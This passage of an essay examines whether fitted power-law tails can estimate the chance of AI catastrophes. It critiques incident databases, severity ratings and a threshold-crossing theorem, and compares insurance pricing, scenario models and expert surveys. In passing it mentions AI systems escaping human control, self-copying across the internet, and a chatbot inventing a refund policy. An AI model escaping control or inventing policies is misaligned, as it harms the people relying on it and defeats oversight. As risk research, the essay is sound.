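| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 1 in 44,000 |
| Wars | 0.41 | 1 in 1,900 |

The last figure is about 80 million times the first. Someone who favours borrowing a curve fitted to past disasters can reasonably argue that AI would do most of its harm through familiar kinds of catastrophe. If a faulty AI warning system started a war, the death toll would still depend on armies, weapons and alliances. The analyst should then keep the curve for wars and estimate how much AI raises their rate. This doesn't work if AI also changes the severity, for example by helping someone design a pathogen that is both lethal and contagious.

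Companies already borrow curves for smaller risks. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using "lookalike" distributions from comparable processes until AI-specific data exist. His example is a delivery business that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. Expert judgement sets the weight and shape of the GPD tail, including the parameter that matters most for extreme losses. After some months of operation, the business can replace these judgements with estimates from its own data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which treats software subscriptions as a form of insurance, reports that there are no loss data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly extreme losses occur together. It describes analogues, such as cloud outages, as the only way to calibrate a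 model.

### What the record of AI incidents contains

The main public record of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the database's editors count any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD runs a monitor that separates actual harms from hazards that could plausibly lead to harm. Entries in the AI Incident Database are text, and *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) warns that they need substantial cleaning before anyone can use them for statistics.

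To fit a tail, an analyst needs a size for each incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) codes 1,901 incidents by type of risk, people affected, level of impact and responsible organisation, but not by severity. The closest thing to a public severity record is the tracker described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, in which a language model rates the severity of about 1,600 incidents.

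Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker, each rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a 1 and only 10 have a 5. The ratings only rank severity, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Giudici and colleagues therefore measured how unevenly incidents are spread across the ratings, which doesn't show how heavy the tail is. Environmental harm was the most concentrated category, apparently because almost all of its ratings are low.

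The research group MIT FutureTech has published a related scale with numerical cut-offs. Level 3 means 1 to 99 deaths, level 4 means mass casualties of up to a million, and level 5 means more than a million. For financial loss, level 5 starts at $100 billion. Ten AI incidents are unlikely to have each cost that much, so either the tracker uses lower cut-offs or some of its ratings are wrong.

Even perfect ratings on this scale would provide little information about the tail. Suppose ten incidents each killed between 100 and 1 million people, and none killed more. Under a power law with exponent a, the share of incidents above 100 deaths that also exceed 1 million is 10,000^(−a). At the 95 percent level, this record would rule out only exponents below about 0.15, which leaves every exponent in the table of borrowed curves possible.

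The ratings may also be one or two levels away from a human's for about 20 percent of incidents, according to an estimate from spot checks in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which describes the original tool. One level can be the difference between 50 deaths and 500,000. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now reports that the tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the supporting study has not yet appeared.

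Other severity labels have similar problems. In an older set of labels in the AI Incident Database, six incidents are "severe", but the definition also covers people who were "almost" killed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used a different field to weight incidents with self-driving vehicles. In that field, 96 percent of these incidents are in the two lowest categories, and known deaths, such as that of the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, are not listed as severe.

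It is also unclear which systems belong in the record. The sample in Giudici and colleagues' paper includes a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, scored 4 for physical harm. This is almost certainly the entry for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after automatic flight controls pushed the planes' noses down. A tail fitted to deaths in the database would depend heavily on this one entry, although the flight software was nothing like a language model.

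Nobody appears to have published a tail fitted to the harm from AI incidents. *RiskNet* (2026) comes closest. It groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents and fits a power law to the number of reports per incident, with α of about 2.53, or a = 1.53. This exponent describes publicity rather than harm, since a celebrity deepfake can get more coverage than a fatal accident.

The intrusions into computer systems by AI agents in 2026 do not fill the gap. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with little supervision. Break-ins are naturally measured in machines entered, records exposed or money spent on repairs, and a curve fitted to any of these cannot give a probability for a number of deaths. Ordinary cybercrime has a longer record, and *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) applies extreme value theory to the losses in registered complaints.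 Using that tail for AI agents would again mean borrowing from a different source of harm, in this case human criminals. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses public cyber incidents more cautiously, to check which kinds of loss an agent could cause, and treats their frequency and dependence as assumptions to vary.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a long study of AI insurance, reports signs that the tail is thickening. It compares an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with later lawsuits over deaths and over tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. This comparison is weak evidence, because the refund was far from the worst AI incident up to that time. The Uber car had already killed someone. More frequent incidents also lead to larger records, even if the tail stays the same. With a = 1, doubling the number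 of incidents typically doubles the size of the largest one.

### A tail derived from a threshold

A theory of how AI systems fail could in principle replace missing data. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) starts from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that change abruptly when a slowly varying quantity c passes a critical value c₀. Below c₀, the system stays in a safe state and the loss Y is zero. Above c₀, the system moves to a new state x, and Y is proportional to x^p.

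Perrier's theorem states that for large y,

P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c₀ + η(y))

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. He concludes that limiting the chance of a huge loss amounts to limiting the chance of crossing the threshold.

This cannot be right as it stands, because as η shrinks, the right-hand side approaches P(c ≥ c₀), which the model assumes is positive. The probability of exceeding any loss, however large, would then never fall below a fixed positive number, which is impossible if losses are finite.

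The mistake comes from the direction of an inequality. The proof assumes that x becomes infinite as c approaches c₀ from above, so the largest losses occur when c has only just crossed. They require c to lie between c₀ and c₀ + η(y), whereas the theorem puts c beyond that range. With this corrected, and with x proportional to (c − c₀)^(−m),

P(Y > y) ∝ y^(−1/(mp))

for large y, provided that c has a positive density at c₀. This is a genuine power law with a = 1/(mp) and ξ = mp. Perrier matches ξ to 1/(mp), which inverts it. However, the corrected model has the strange property that a system slightly past the threshold does more damage than one far past it.

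His worked example is a "fold", where x instead grows like the square root of c − c₀, so m is 1/2 and larger crossings cause larger losses. The offset is then proportional to y^(1/(mp)), which grows without limit, contrary to the theorem's assumption. If the loss is x², for instance, the offset is proportional to y, and the loss inherits the tail of c.

| Loss beyond the threshold | Distribution of c | Tail of the loss |
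|---|---|---|
| infinite at c₀, then falls | any with positive density at c₀ | power law, a = 1/(mp) |
| grows with c | has an upper limit | has an upper limit |
| grows with c | bell curve or exponential | ξ = 0 |
| grows with c | power law with exponent b | power law, a = b/(mp) |

The model can therefore produce any kind of tail, depending on what the analyst assumes about c. The example also lacks the safe state that the model requires below the threshold. Perrier describes the system by the potential x³ − cx, whose resting states are the points where the slope, 3x² − c, is zero, and there are none when c is negative. There is no jump at the threshold either, because the new state starts at zero just above it. A potential with two valleys would produce a real jump, but to a finite state, and the far tail would again depend on c.

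The argument still gives an upper limit on the chance of a loss of any size. A loss occurs only if c crosses the threshold, so it can be no more likely than the crossing. To use this limit, a developer would have to know what c measures. Perrier leaves this open, suggesting computing power or the strength of attacks, among other things. Developers deliberately increase computing power every year, so the question is mostly when it will pass a threshold, and a fixed probability distribution describes that badly.

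### Thirty hypothetical incidents

Suppose a future database recorded deaths properly. As a purely hypothetical example, let it contain 30 AI incidents with more than 10 deaths each, and let the tail exponent come out at exactly 1. The chance that such an incident kills more than a billion people is

(1,000,000,000/10)^(−1) = 10⁻⁸

or 1 in 100 million. The standard error of a is 1/√30, or about 0.18, so its 95 percent range is 0.64 to 1.36. The chance then lies between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹¹, a factor of roughly 500,000 from one end to the other.

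The Bayesian formula used for the planner's ten explosions averages over this uncertainty and gives about 1 in 1.7 million, nearly 60 times the best estimate. All of these figures depend on the power law being correct. The largest of the 30 incidents would typically have killed about 440 people, so the power law has to hold for events more than 2 million times deadlier than any in the record.

### Would the conditions hold for AI?

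The calculation assumes that one process produces both small and large harms. Most ways for AI to kill a few dozen people, such as a fault in a vehicle or a piece of medical software, have little in common with an engineered pandemic or with AI systems that escape human control. Suppose that one incident in 1,000 is of a different kind and has a 1 percent chance of killing a billion people. This adds 10⁻⁵ to the chance that any given incident kills that many, which is a thousand times the fitted estimate. A record of 30 incidents would have a 97 percent chance of containing none of that kind. Sornette calls events of this sort dragon-kings, but a test for them needs at least one in the data.

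The assumption that the process is stationary is even harder to defend. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is a factor of 8 per year, or about 500 in three years. METR, an organisation that measures these abilities, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks no longer gave reliable results above 16 hours.

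Task length does not measure harm, and nobody knows how one translates into the other. A simple model shows why it could matter for the tail. Suppose the deaths from an incident grow at a rate g per day, and on each day there is a chance s that someone stops it. By the same reasoning as for epidemics with exponential growth, deaths follow a power law with

a = s/g

If g and s are equal, a is 1. If better AI doubles the speed at which harm spreads and nobody responds any faster, a falls to 0.5, and the chance that an incident that kills more than 10 people goes on to kill a billion rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. If AI also helps defenders respond twice as fast, a would return to 1. We could not tell from the old incidents which of these had happened.

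Exposure changes quickly too. Trout and colleagues estimate that each year from 2023 to 2025, recorded incidents with the most advanced AI roughly doubled while usage grew 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent over the two years. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Suppose the 30 incidents in the hypothetical record happened over ten years. If the yearly number then doubled every year, the next decade would have about 6,100 incidents, and the chance of a billion deaths in that decade would rise about 200-fold with no change in the tail.

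The mix of incidents is also changing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share fell for incidents caused by systems that were not capable enough. An analyst who pools these years is therefore fitting one curve to a mix that has already changed.

Copies of one model also violate independence. Trout and colleagues note that over 80 percent of business deployments depend on three companies' models, and that an update reaches every copy of a model at once, which never happens with human employees. Suppose 100,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about 100 fail each day, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. If one shared fault causes all the failures, all 100,000 copies fail together on one day in 1,000, on average, and none fail on the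 other days. The average is still 100 failures a day, but a year of records would probably contain none.

Shared faults also reduce the information in the data. If the 30 hypothetical incidents came from only ten separate faults, and incidents from the same fault were nearly identical, the 95 percent range would widen to about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻³. An analyst could count each fault once, as hydrologists do with storms, but would then have only ten observations.

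Setting a ceiling on the harm is the easiest condition to meet. For deaths, the ceiling is the world's population, though knowing the ceiling alone does little to help estimate the chance of coming near it. Other harms are harder to measure this way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its tracker leaves out diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. A permanent loss of human control over AI might kill nobody at first, and no one has proposed a convincing way to measure it in the same units as accidents.

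### Prices, starting points and floors

Insurers have the best practical reason to fit a tail, because they can limit the extrapolation by limiting what they pay. Suppose AI losses above $1 million follow a power law with a = 1, and a policy pays up to $1 billion per loss. The average payment for a loss above $1 million is then

$1 million × (1 + ln 1,000) = $7.9 million

With a = 0.8 the price would be $15.9 million, and with a = 1.2 it would be $4.7 million. An error of 0.2 in the exponent changes the price by a factor of about two, but it changes the chance of a billion deaths in the hypothetical record by a factor of 40.

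Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, doubt that fitted curves would suffice even here, because models based on past losses would always lag behind the technology. They want insurers to supplement these models with tests of each customer's AI systems. They also point out that insurers priced the risks of nuclear power remarkably accurately in the 1970s with very little data. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones.

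A fitted tail might also serve as a disciplined starting point, as Grilo proposed for wars, but the hypothetical record constrains that starting point only loosely. At three incidents a year, the best estimate gives a chance of about 1 in 3 million that one kills a billion people within ten years. Someone who believes the chance is 1 percent needs evidence that raises the odds by a factor of about 34,000. The required factor is 46 at the top of the 95 percent range and 25 million at the bottom. Two people who accept the same data and the same curve could therefore disagree about whether a given piece of evidence is enough.

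The fitted curve may overstate the risk from familiar kinds of accidents. The estimate is therefore not a lower bound on the risk from AI, even though AI can already contribute to such accidents and any new mechanism can only add to that risk. If ordinary accidents run out of potential victims at around a million deaths, their true chance of killing a billion people is practically zero, and this could not be detected from 30 incidents that killed a few hundred people at most. Better safeguards could lower the risk further. The mixture with one unusual incident in 1,000 shows that the estimate is not an upper bound either.

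I think the critics are right about catastrophes on this scale. The true probability could be a thousand times the estimate if a mechanism absent from the record can cause one, or almost zero if the tail falls off faster beyond the recorded data. More incidents of the familiar kind would narrow the statistical range of the estimate but wouldn't rule out either possibility.

### Scenario models and expert surveys

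The alternatives to a fitted tail need different inputs. A scenario model breaks a catastrophe into steps, each of which can have its own evidence. For an engineered pandemic, the steps might be that someone wants to cause one, an AI system gives useful help, the pathogen works, and public health measures fail. Testing an AI system on the riskiest queries could inform the estimate for the second step, but not the fourth.

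Multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to a catastrophe also multiplies the errors in those estimates. If each of five steps has a chance between 10 and 30 percent, the chance of all five is between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 400. The analyst may also leave out a route to catastrophe, or treat steps as independent when one cause makes several more likely.

In other scenario models, the probability of catastrophe is an assumption. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare futures in which AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, and ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. They find the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might refuse to develop such AI unless the risk could be brought to zero. The result can reverse if extra wealth adds to welfare without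 limit. These conclusions help someone who already has a range of probabilities, but they don't show which probability is right.

Researchers can ask experts for the probability directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, so that participants could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. For each type of risk in their field, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity. For AI with dangerous capabilities, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 21.5 percent if current practices continue and 12 percent with practical safeguards.

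"Catastrophic" here means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. The financial threshold is fairly low, given that Trout and colleagues put American losses from a faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024 at tens of billions of dollars. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They compare these figures with results from forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths and gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

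A severity curve could reconcile the two sets of figures. If the 21.5 percent referred only to events with more than a million deaths, a power law with an exponent between about 0.6 and 1.15 would give the tournament range at 800 million deaths. Many past disasters have similar exponents. But the match may be a coincidence, because different people answered different questions, and many of the experts may have been thinking of financial or political harm rather than deaths. Even so, a large gap between two forecasts need not mean that the forecasters disagree.

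Expert estimates and scenario models are also limited by the lack of data. Experts cannot learn from past errors in estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, and a scenario model needs their judgement for any step that nobody can test. Unlike a fitted tail, however, both can account for a planned safeguard or a newly discovered AI ability before it has affected any incident.

### Precaution without a forecast

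Taleb draws a different conclusion from heavy tails, that ignorance about the tail is a reason for more caution. In *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2020), written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue that a single expected number of deaths is nearly useless when a few extreme outcomes dominate the average. They say decisions should depend on how bad those outcomes are and how much it would cost to avoid them. In the hypothetical record, uncertainty about the exponent alone raised the average probability nearly 60-fold.

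*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues, argues that precaution should override ordinary cost-benefit analysis only when there is a risk of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread everywhere. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to almost 10 percent over a thousand years, and no later gain compensates for extinction. A dangerous factory would not qualify, because its harm stays local.

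Whether AI calls for strict precaution depends on how its failures spread. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice can cause serious but limited harm, while the harm from an AI system that can copy itself across the internet might not stay limited. Judging which kind of harm to expect requires knowledge of the mechanisms, even if it doesn't require a precise probability. Critics of strict precaution add that delay also carries a risk of catastrophe, since AI might help to prevent a pandemic or end one sooner. Taleb and his colleagues could answer that humanity can recover from a delayed benefit but not from ruin. That answer is weaker if the delay leaves humanity exposed to a pandemic that AI would have stopped. In that case, the planner again needs some estimate of how likely each disaster is.
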